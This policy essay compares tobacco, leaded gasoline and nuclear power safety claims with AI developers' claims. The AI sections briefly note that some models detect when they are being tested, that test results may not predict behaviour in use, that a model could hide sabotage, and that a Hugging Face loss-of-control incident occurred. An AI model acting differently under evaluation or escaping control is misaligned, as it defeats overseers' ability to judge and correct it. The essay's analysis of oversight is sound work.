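These papers contradict the companies' public statements, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had convinced themselves those statements were true. But the papers came mostly from scientists, and an executive might say that he never read them. The D.C. Circuit said that to prove intent to defraud, the government had to show the state of mind of the particular people who made, ordered or approved a false statement. But a court could infer their knowledge from the circumstances, including a pattern of company research that pointed to one conclusion, so an executive would gain little by not reading the laboratory's reports.

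### Research that avoided the question

John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, persuaded tobacco executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee as a result, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved the smoke carcinogenic, although such research might have supplied the proof.

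In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of the scientists surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease. Much of their research may have been good, but the companies could still point to their spending on it whenever someone asked what they were doing about cancer.

Tobacco companies also paid for "special projects" to get favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. According to 1966 minutes quoted in court papers published by PBS, industry bodies were assigned to collect predictions about smoking "which have not come true".

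Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy in a 1972 memorandum as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wanted to give the public two other explanations: that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking, and that smokers differ from non-smokers in some inborn way that causes both the smoking and the cancer.

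The second idea is logically possible, and Doll and Hill had considered a common cause themselves. But in 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers die of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, a hidden trait can account for the whole difference only if it is at least ten times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker had the trait, no more than one non-smoker in ten could have it, and nobody had found such a trait.

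In 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. The committee behind it reviewed 25 case-control studies and seven studies that followed people forward in time. In those seven, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The American Tobacco Company had two studies of its own that found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, who smoked heavily. The committee rejected both because they compared employees with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and lacked records of which workers smoked.

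Tobacco executives did not invent these methods. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces many of them to a research foundation that sugar companies had set up by the 1940s.

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

The companies had agreed not to compete on health, but they soon competed on it by implication. They sold filtered cigarettes, and later "light" and low-tar ones, to smokers who were worried about cancer or thinking of quitting.

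The tar figure for a cigarette came from a machine that drew puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Manufacturers could lower the figure by putting tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. But to get the nicotine they craved, smokers of low-tar brands inhaled more deeply, puffed more often, covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or smoked more cigarettes. If a cigarette delivers half the usual nicotine and tar in a standard puff, a smoker who draws in twice as much smoke gets the usual dose of both.

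According to the D.C. Circuit, the tobacco companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier. Evidence at trial suggested that for some time they understood why better than health officials did, while they promoted "health reassurance" brands. Outsiders could study lung cancer without the industry's help because the patients were in public hospitals, but they were slower to learn how people smoked a particular design of cigarette because the companies kept their research on this secret.

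### What the denial protected

Smokers needed a reason not to quit. A 1953 document in Hill & Knowlton's files describes the task as freeing millions of Americans from the "guilty fear" they would feel whenever they lit a cigarette. In January 1954, according to Gallup, 41 percent of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The figure reached 92 percent in 1999.

The burden of proof also favored the companies. Nobody required them to show that cigarettes were safe, so a legislator who wanted to restrict sales had to show that cigarettes were dangerous, and the companies could always ask for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott (2025) quotes him in *Smokescreen* to warn people who want conclusive evidence before regulating AI. Congress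 required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no secure authority over cigarettes until 2009.

The companies also ran campaigns that looked like public service. In states considering limits on marketing to young people, they ran a program that supposedly helped parents keep children from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the program was really meant to convince politicians that they did not need to regulate.

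In court, a sick smoker had to prove that cigarettes caused the illness, and the companies replied that science had not settled the question. They also argued that smokers had always known the risks. The two arguments were hard to reconcile, but either could defeat a lawsuit. The warning on the pack supported the second argument. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labeling law blocked claims that companies should have warned smokers more clearly after 1969, though it allowed claims of fraud. Panzer judged in his memorandum that the strategy had worked in litigation and politics and was failing only with the public.

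### How the denial failed

Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to hand over their documents. In the 1990s almost every state sued, mostly to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The argument that smokers knew the risks was much less effective against the states, which had not chosen to smoke. One company, Liggett, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helped the state attorneys general against its competitors. Liggett sold discount cigarettes and advertised little, so it had less to lose than its rivals from admitting this, much as the model by Coglianese and colleagues would predict.

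In 1998 the major manufacturers settled with 46 states, having already settled with the other four. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, limit their marketing, and close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute.

The settlement did not require the companies to concede the science. In October 1999 Philip Morris said on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. When a shareholder treated this as an admission, the company argued through a representative's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was not one, because the website reported what doctors believed and the company had not said it agreed.

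The federal government sued tobacco companies in September 1999 under the racketeering law, which Congress wrote with organized crime in mind. The trial lasted nine months. The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the law's specific requirements. A judge fined Philip Morris $2.75 million for breaching an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

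Judge Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006, finding that they had deceived the public about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research. Her opinion contained more than 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). She did not accept all of the government's allegations, finding that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back designs that could have made cigarettes less hazardous. The appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009 and noted that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends to mislead.

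The penalties were mild compared with the findings. Anti-smoking groups proposed that the companies spend up to $108 billion on programs against smoking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Judge Kessler refused because the appeals court had limited her to preventing future fraud. She could order the companies to stop using words such as "light" and to publish corrections. The companies fought over the corrections for years. The statements appeared on websites and cigarette packs only in 2018, and in shops only in 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

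### Reduced-risk claims after 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 shifted the burden of proof to companies that want to market a tobacco product as less harmful. They must first get permission from the FDA by showing that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the population as a whole. Because the product is judged by actual use, a good result from a smoking machine, like those light cigarettes achieved, is no longer enough. The population requirement addresses the risk that a safer product may attract people who would never have smoked or keep others from quitting.

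The law also has an easier route for a company that can show reduced exposure to harmful substances but cannot yet show less disease. In 2020 the FDA let Philip Morris say that switching completely to IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to let it say that IQOS reduces the risk of disease. Regulators had learned to take the difference between these two claims seriously, though consumers may not notice it.

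The industry tried to influence the thinking behind such rules. Before the law passed, the FDA commissioned *Clearing the Smoke*, an expert report on reduced-risk products. *Tobacco Company Efforts* uses internal documents to describe how lawyers and consultants helped Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds prepare messages for the report's authors. The companies were satisfied with the report and planned to use its principles for their own ends.

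### How far the comparison fits AI

In an interview that CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast in November 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI companies that were not open about the risks could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them. The disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus partly address the failure to talk about dangers, but not the failure to prevent them.

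The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, also draws on tobacco. It recommends more disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, and whistleblower protection. The history of light cigarettes supports these recommendations well, because the companies had the crucial research. The history of lung cancer supports them less, because Doll and Hill published their evidence in 1950 and the federal government still did not seriously regulate cigarettes for decades. Openness would not have been enough without a rule requiring someone to act on the evidence.

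Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, much as doctors could study smokers, but they cannot easily study one that a developer uses only internally. As with the smoking machine, a model's test results may not predict how it behaves in use. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different one. Meta described the first as an experimental version optimized for conversation. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which was not a problem with cigarettes.

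Cigarette companies made conditional commitments too. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that if the company had any thought or knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another vice president repeated the promise in 1972. The company itself decided whether the condition had been met, and never found that it had. Philip Morris kept its promise on the record while denying the facts that would have triggered it, whereas Anthropic openly withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause and explained why.

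In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public as tobacco companies did, and points to their funding of researchers. Such funding is common. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken their money. But a grant does not show that a finding is false. The case against the Council for Tobacco Research was stronger because the tobacco industry had written down the purpose of the research in its own papers.

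In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) sees the states' tobacco suits as a model for Florida's case against OpenAI and for more than 20 other suits against the company. Courts have refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The tobacco suits depended heavily on internal documents, and the AI suits may too, but there is not yet a public collection of AI company documents comparable to the tobacco archives.

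### Advertising danger instead of denying it

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, thinks the comparison with tobacco misses what is new. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that most industries responded to evidence of harm by spreading doubt, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophe. He thinks this talk makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the developers can control what they have built.

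Kayser-Bril is right that AI developers advertise danger, but they also still offer reassurance. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival, and it also argues that its current models carry very low risk. Kayser-Bril himself notes that experts for Meta and YouTube recently argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. A company can deny present harm while warning of future harm, and doing both would serve the purpose he describes.

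His evidence that the warnings weakened regulation rests mostly on timing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Ordinary lobbying could also explain that. The Act as passed in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing large-scale risks, so the warnings probably produced more regulation in that case.

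The companies did not invent the fear either. A 2016 White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed machines that people could no longer control, although Kayser-Bril cites US government documents from that year as free of such concerns. The report did advise that the idea should have little effect on current policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Kayser-Bril also says the warnings are based more on films than on facts, but the Hugging Face incident three months later was a real loss of control of the kind they describe, though it was far from the end of civilization.

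His argument is stronger when he asks whether the people giving the warnings act on them. Elon Musk signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 and announced his own AI company that July. But inconsistency does not establish a plan to mislead, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably repeated the story because they saw it working, rather than agreeing on it in secret. The companies' memoranda supported the tobacco verdict, and nobody has produced comparable documents for this theory.

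His contrast also leaves out that the warning Congress required on cigarette packs later helped the companies in court, because they could say that smokers had accepted a known risk. An AI developer might try the same defense, but it would be weaker. A smoker who read the pack could at least decide to quit, while a warning about human extinction does not help a parent judge whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

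## Leaded gasoline: research controlled by the maker

For most of the twentieth century, American drivers burned gasoline that contained lead. Anyone who lived near a road breathed some of the lead and, unlike a smoker, could not choose to stop. The manufacturers said the amounts were too small to hurt the public, and for about forty years they paid for most of the research on whether that was true.

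### Why General Motors chose lead

A gasoline engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air inside a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon, but in the engines of the time it also caused "knock", in which part of the mixture exploded before the flame reached it. Knock made an alarming noise and could damage the engine. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021), researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, on December 9, 1921, and the engine ran more quietly and with more power. A few grams per gallon were enough. The compound broke down in the heat of the cylinder into fine lead particles, which slowed the reactions that cause knock. Much of the lead then left through the exhaust pipe.

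Adding lead to a gallon of gasoline cost about a penny. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, calculated in 1923 that General Motors could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors also wanted more powerful cars to sell against Ford's plain Model T, and Standard Oil of New Jersey faced rival refiners that had their own high-powered fuels. In 1924 the two companies formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive under a brand name that did not mention lead.

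In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could reduce engine knock, although he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene did so. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, admitting in May 1925 that alcohols and some kinds of gasoline ran without knock, but adding that the great volume of ordinary gasoline did not.

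The alternatives had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. One speaker expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of fuel, which would have required at least 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Benzene blends made up 70 percent of the gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923, by Standard Oil's figures, but benzene is poisonous too. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, some refiners had begun to sell unleaded high-octane gasoline, which resists knock. The companies therefore had several options, and they chose the cheapest and most profitable.

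### The company's veto and the deaths at Bayway

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, after scientists had warned against it. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust on busy streets. One of the service's directors objected that experiments might take a year and suggested asking industry for the data. When the Surgeon General wrote to the chairman of DuPont, which was to manufacture the additive, Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental results.

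General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to leaded exhaust. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses the bureau's letters to trace how the contract changed. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its final conclusions. By June 1924 the company could comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them, and the bureau agreed. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their correspondence so that a leak would do less damage.

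In late October 1924, before the bureau had published anything, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began hallucinating and became violent. Five of the 49 workers died within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Men had already died at DuPont and General Motors plants, but hardly anyone outside the companies had connected the cases. At a press conference, Midgley washed his hands in the fluid to show it was safe, although he had taken a long vacation the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

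The bureau released its findings on October 31, calling the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Several scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, criticized the experimenters for keeping the cages well ventilated and not letting lead dust accumulate, as it would in a garage.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. New York State banned only the concentrated additive, so a driver could legally fill his tank in Buffalo and then face punishment on reaching New York City. By then, nobody denied that the concentrate could kill. The companies' safety claim was about the gasoline sold to drivers, which contained roughly one part concentrate in 1,300.

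### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on May 5, 1925. Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of Surgeon General Hugh Cumming's May 20 conference, but speakers there already spoke of the suspension as a fact. Cumming told them that no federal law let him restrict the product even if they found it harmful. He could investigate and inform the public.

Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that might make each gallon go 50 percent further. Many officials expected the country to run short of oil, so this was a serious argument. He said that only proof, not fears, should make the companies give it up. Health officials from Detroit and Ohio added that more than two years of sales had produced no known injuries among the public. Emery Hayhurst, the Ohio official, was also a consultant to Ethyl, which Rosner and Markowitz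 say was not known at the time.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, tried to calculate how much lead people would inhale from exhaust. A man working in a busy New York street for ten hours breathed 4,000 to 5,000 liters of air, of which about one part in 10,000 was carbon monoxide from exhaust. If the cars burned leaded gasoline, each liter of carbon monoxide would come with a little over a milligram of lead, so the man would inhale about half a milligram a day. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. He conceded that some of the lead would stick in the muffler, but even a generous allowance for that left a small safety margin for exhaust that a whole city would breathe every day.

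David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, doubted that doctors would notice the harm. He said that in trades that used lead, only a few workers developed the recognizable symptoms of lead poisoning, while many more had anemia, stomach trouble or vague ill health. Hamilton thought that a careful employer could control lead within a factory, but she asked how anyone would control it across the country. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done in wartime after a solvent used on aircraft killed 12 workers.

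Some critics wanted the conference to call for a halt to sales. Howard was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. In its final resolution, the conference praised the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to report by January 1, at public expense.

### What 252 men could show

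The committee had about seven months. Its investigators could not expose people to leaded gasoline and wait, so they went to southwestern Ohio, where drivers had used it longest and some still did. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes five groups of men:

| Group | Men examined |
|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 |
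| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, ordinary gasoline | 21 |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in trades with a known lead hazard | 61 |

Doctors measured the lead in the men's feces, tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, and looked for stippling, a spotting of the red blood cells that lead can cause. The last group, who certainly worked with lead, was included to check the method. If the tests could not find lead in these men, a clean result from the drivers would be meaningless. This publicly funded study was better than what the companies had produced.

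The study found some stippling and slight storage of lead but no obvious poisoning, and in January 1926 the committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that states regulated the fuel. But only 134 of the men had used or handled leaded gasoline, none of them for much more than two years. If the fuel had seriously injured 1 in 100 such men in that time, there would still have been about a 26 percent chance of seeing no injuries among the 134. All the subjects were adult men fit enough to work, so the study could not show how the fuel affected children. The men in the comparison groups also lived in cities where other people's cars burned leaded gasoline, so comparing the groups would not have revealed any harm common to everyone. Exposure had also been low, because Ethyl had sold only about 300 million gallons in all, or 2 percent of the 15 billion that speakers had discussed as a year's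 consumption.

The committee understood most of this. In its own report in the same bulletin (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), it warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even a little lead stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for federal money to continue it.

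The government did not follow their advice. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, wrote that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under Public Health Service supervision. Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe had told the conference that if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public from leaded gasoline, the company would immediately stop distributing it. Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a valuable material on the basis of opinions. This principle, that use continues until someone demonstrates harm, became known as the Kehoe rule. Like the cigarette companies' commitments, it was conditional, and the company kept the decision for itself.

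The rule is reasonable for some hazards. Almost any new product might hurt someone, and a society that banned each one on suspicion would lose a great deal. The rule can work when the harm is quick and easy to recognize. For example, Ethyl at first shipped small cans of concentrate for filling stations to mix into gasoline themselves, and withdrew them when its medical committee judged the practice dangerous.

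Lead from exhaust builds up in the bones over years, so the public would have absorbed the dose before anyone could demonstrate harm. In April 1925, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". By then refiners and carmakers would have built their businesses around leaded fuel, and stopping would cost far more than it would have in 1925.

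Universal use also removes the comparison that would reveal the damage. Suppose exhaust lowers every child's intelligence score by 5 points. No doctor would notice this in any one patient, because a child who would have scored 105 scores 100. A researcher comparing two neighborhoods would find no difference, since children in both have lost the same 5 points. To detect the loss, the researcher needs children who have absorbed much less lead, and every year of sales makes them harder to find.

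Under the Kehoe rule, the absence of a study counted in the company's favor. Kehoe was a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, and he headed a laboratory named after Kettering. Unlike the tobacco industry's research committee, which mostly avoided studying smoking, he studied lead directly for decades. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of it for months or years, and concluded that adults showed no noticeable symptoms below about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood. Much of this work may have been careful, but testing adults for symptoms could not reveal a small loss of intelligence in children, and almost nobody else had the money to investigate. Kovarik quotes a Public Health Service official who called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research in a field.

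### The contaminated baseline

Kehoe also held that lead in the body was natural, and that the body took it in with food and water and excreted it at about the same rate, so a little more from exhaust would do no harm. His first evidence came in 1925, from men he had recruited through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, as a comparison group for garage workers. He chose Columbus because nobody had sold leaded gasoline there. His laboratory found lead in samples from all of the first ten men it tested.

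The result surprised Kehoe, and the Harvard doctors at the conference did not believe it. Joseph Aub had found no lead in the stools of normal people in New England, and Edsall concluded that Kehoe's team had made a technical error or overlooked some exposure. Kehoe knew that his comparison animals had absorbed lead from dust because the company had stored returned cans of concentrate in the room. The men he tested might have picked up lead from some other source in a similar way. Over the years, however, Kehoe came to treat the lead he found in ordinary people as normal.

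Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so geochemists can date a meteorite from the lead in it. Patterson kept finding far too much lead because it was getting into his samples from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. He had to develop much stricter methods of keeping a laboratory clean, which let him see that earlier researchers had confused typical modern levels of lead with natural ones.

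In 1965 Patterson wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. They could not, and samples of polar ice and deep-sea sediment later confirmed that layers formed since the industrial revolution contained far more lead than older ones.

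Even if Kehoe was right that people excreted about as much lead as they took in, this would show only that their bodies had adjusted to the exposure, not that it was natural or safe. Patterson's measurements removed the main reason for assuming that the lead did no harm, but they did not establish how much harm it did, and he went beyond them when he told the public that it faced "severe chronic lead insult". According to Kovarik, Patterson lost research funding over the affair, and members of Caltech's visiting board who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him.

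### From proof of harm to risk of harm

In 1970 Congress allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". The official who wrote the agency's first proposal had trouble finding scientists to support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, and there were few published studies to cite. The industry's control of research for forty years was probably a major reason. In November 1973, after a court ordered it to reach a decision, the EPA required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

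Ethyl, DuPont and others sued and initially won when a panel of judges threw the rule out in December 1974. The panel set a legal standard close to Kehoe's rule. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the agency had to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population.

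In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that "endanger" must mean something less than actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes without damage. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk. It could also count lead from exhaust together with lead from food and paint. The companies had wanted the agency to judge their product alone, but the court observed that lead in the blood is the same whatever its source, so the effect of any single source is almost impossible to isolate. The EPA still had to produce evidence of the risk, because the companies, unlike drug makers, did not have to prove their product safe before selling it.

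The judges repeated Kehoe's baseline in their opinion, writing that everyone has 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, even where the air contains almost none.

Lead disappeared from American gasoline partly for health reasons and partly because it ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants out of exhaust. A separate rule required gas stations to sell unleaded fuel for cars with converters, and the oil companies challenged that rule in court too. Demand for leaded fuel shrank as old cars wore out. In 1985, the EPA reduced the permitted amount of lead much further, as Judge Silberman recounts in a later case.

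In national health surveys, the average American's blood lead fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the lead in gasoline. The average dropped from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 2.8 by around 1990, though manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans in those years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the research, states that no level of lead is now known to be safe.

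In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how much the lead had lowered Americans' IQs. They took blood tests of young children from national surveys since 1976, used gasoline records to estimate levels for earlier decades, and applied published findings on how IQ falls as blood lead rises. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. The total is rough because the figures for children born before the surveys are inferred and the blood tests cannot distinguish gasoline lead from paint lead.

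### How far the comparison fits AI

AI developers hold most of the data about their models and pay for much of the research on them, as Ethyl did with lead. Outsiders can test the models that developers release, just as anyone in 1923 could buy leaded gasoline at a filling station and measure the exhaust. Patterson needed nothing from Ethyl to find the pollution, but outsiders lacked steady funding from someone with no stake in the answer. Access is a harder problem with the models that developers use only internally, as it was with the tetraethyl lead plants, where nobody outside knew about the poisonings until men died at Bayway.

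The 1924 Bureau of Mines report carried a government agency's name, but the bureau's contract gave the company the right to approve what the agency published. An AI developer that cites an outside review should therefore disclose who could delay or edit it. METR reports when a document contains redactions, which is an improvement on the bureau's failure to disclose the company's approval right.

AI has a similar baseline problem. Anthropic based its February 2026 argument about sabotage partly on experience with earlier models. Comparing a new model with earlier ones can show that it is typical, but if they all shared an undetected flaw, the new model would look normal for the same reason that Kehoe's men in Columbus did. Researchers studying how chatbots affect children's learning also need measurements from children who rarely use chatbots, and these will become harder to get as use spreads.

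The comparison is weaker on speed, because lead did its damage over decades, while the Hugging Face attack took days and left a victim who could report it. Kehoe's rule might be adequate for AI failures that are visible, limited and reversible, but it would fail even more completely for a sudden catastrophe than it did for lead, because only the catastrophe itself would prove the harm.

Ethyl also took its product off the general market while the government studied it, a step AI developers have so far said they would take only together. The pause lasted about a year and produced a seven-month study of men who had already used the fuel and a request for longer research that Congress never funded. A pause in AI development could be wasted in the same way unless governments decide beforehand what researchers must find out, who will pay them, and whether sales can resume if the researchers need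 more time.

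## US nuclear power: insurance, risk estimates and peer inspection

An American nuclear plant cannot operate without a license, and to get one its owner has to show that the plant is safe. The burden of proof was therefore on the company from the start, which was never the case with leaded gasoline. The most important safety claim, made by both utilities and the federal government, was that a disastrous accident was extremely unlikely. No such accident had ever happened, but in the 1950s neither the utilities nor the government had enough operating experience to know how likely one was.

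### The license and the insurance gap

An applicant for a license submits a safety analysis to show that the plant would survive "design basis accidents", such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, even on pessimistic assumptions. The plant also needs several layers of protection, so that no single failure releases radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants the license only if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected. Congress called for more efficient licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, but the applicant still has to show that the plant is safe enough (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the licenses, and it also had the job of promoting nuclear power.

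In the 1950s, companies could not buy enough insurance to make use of a reactor license. Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims and spread each loss over many customers. Reactors had no history of claims, and there would be only a few of them, so one disaster could cost far more than insurers had ever collected in premiums. By pooling their money, insurers could offer $60 million in coverage. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Price-Anderson Act* that power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the business unless it limited their liability.

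While Congress was considering such a limit, it asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957 with a study called WASH-740. It assumed a reactor far smaller than those that utilities later built, and estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed that September, covered only a small part of that:

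| | Amount in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Property damage in the worst accident | $7 billion |
| Private insurance | $60 million |
| Federal payment above the insurance | $500 million |
| Limit on total liability | $560 million |

Victims of the worst accident would have had a legal claim to about 8 cents for each dollar of damage.

The AEC put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC got this figure by polling experts and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability. If the figure was right, the expected property damage from each reactor was only $7,000 a year, a premium any utility could have paid. The insurers' refusal meant that nobody in the private sector was backing the estimate with more than $60 million. It does not prove that the insurers disbelieved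 the AEC, because a pool with $60 million cannot pay $7 billion, however unlikely the loss is.

Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Since 1966, victims of a major release of radiation have not had to prove fault, though they still have to show that it caused their injury. Since 1975, the owners of all large reactors have had to contribute if damage from an accident at one of them exceeds its insurance. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and the owners would then pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. With a 5 percent surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that. The cap for an accident at three reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion, about half the reported damage to the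 public from the Fukushima accident in Japan.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares owners the full cost of the accidents they might cause. Residents cannot make up the difference through ordinary American property policies, which exclude nuclear accidents. Supporters answer that the system pays victims quickly. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, insurers already had money ready for their living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

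### Multiplying small probabilities

Until the mid-1960s, engineers counted on a reactor's containment building to hold in the radioactivity from any accident. In 1966 reviewers realized that in the much larger reactors then on order, a melted core might break through it. Manufacturers proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and an industry association declared that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that this reliance on cooling meant engineers could no longer say a disaster was impossible, only that it was very improbable. They therefore needed a way to calculate the probability.

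Probabilistic risk assessment does this by starting with a fault and asking whether each safeguard works. An analyst draws a branch for each answer, which produces a diagram called an event tree, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment also fails 1 time in 100:

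| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | About once in 1,010 years |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | About once in 101,000 years |
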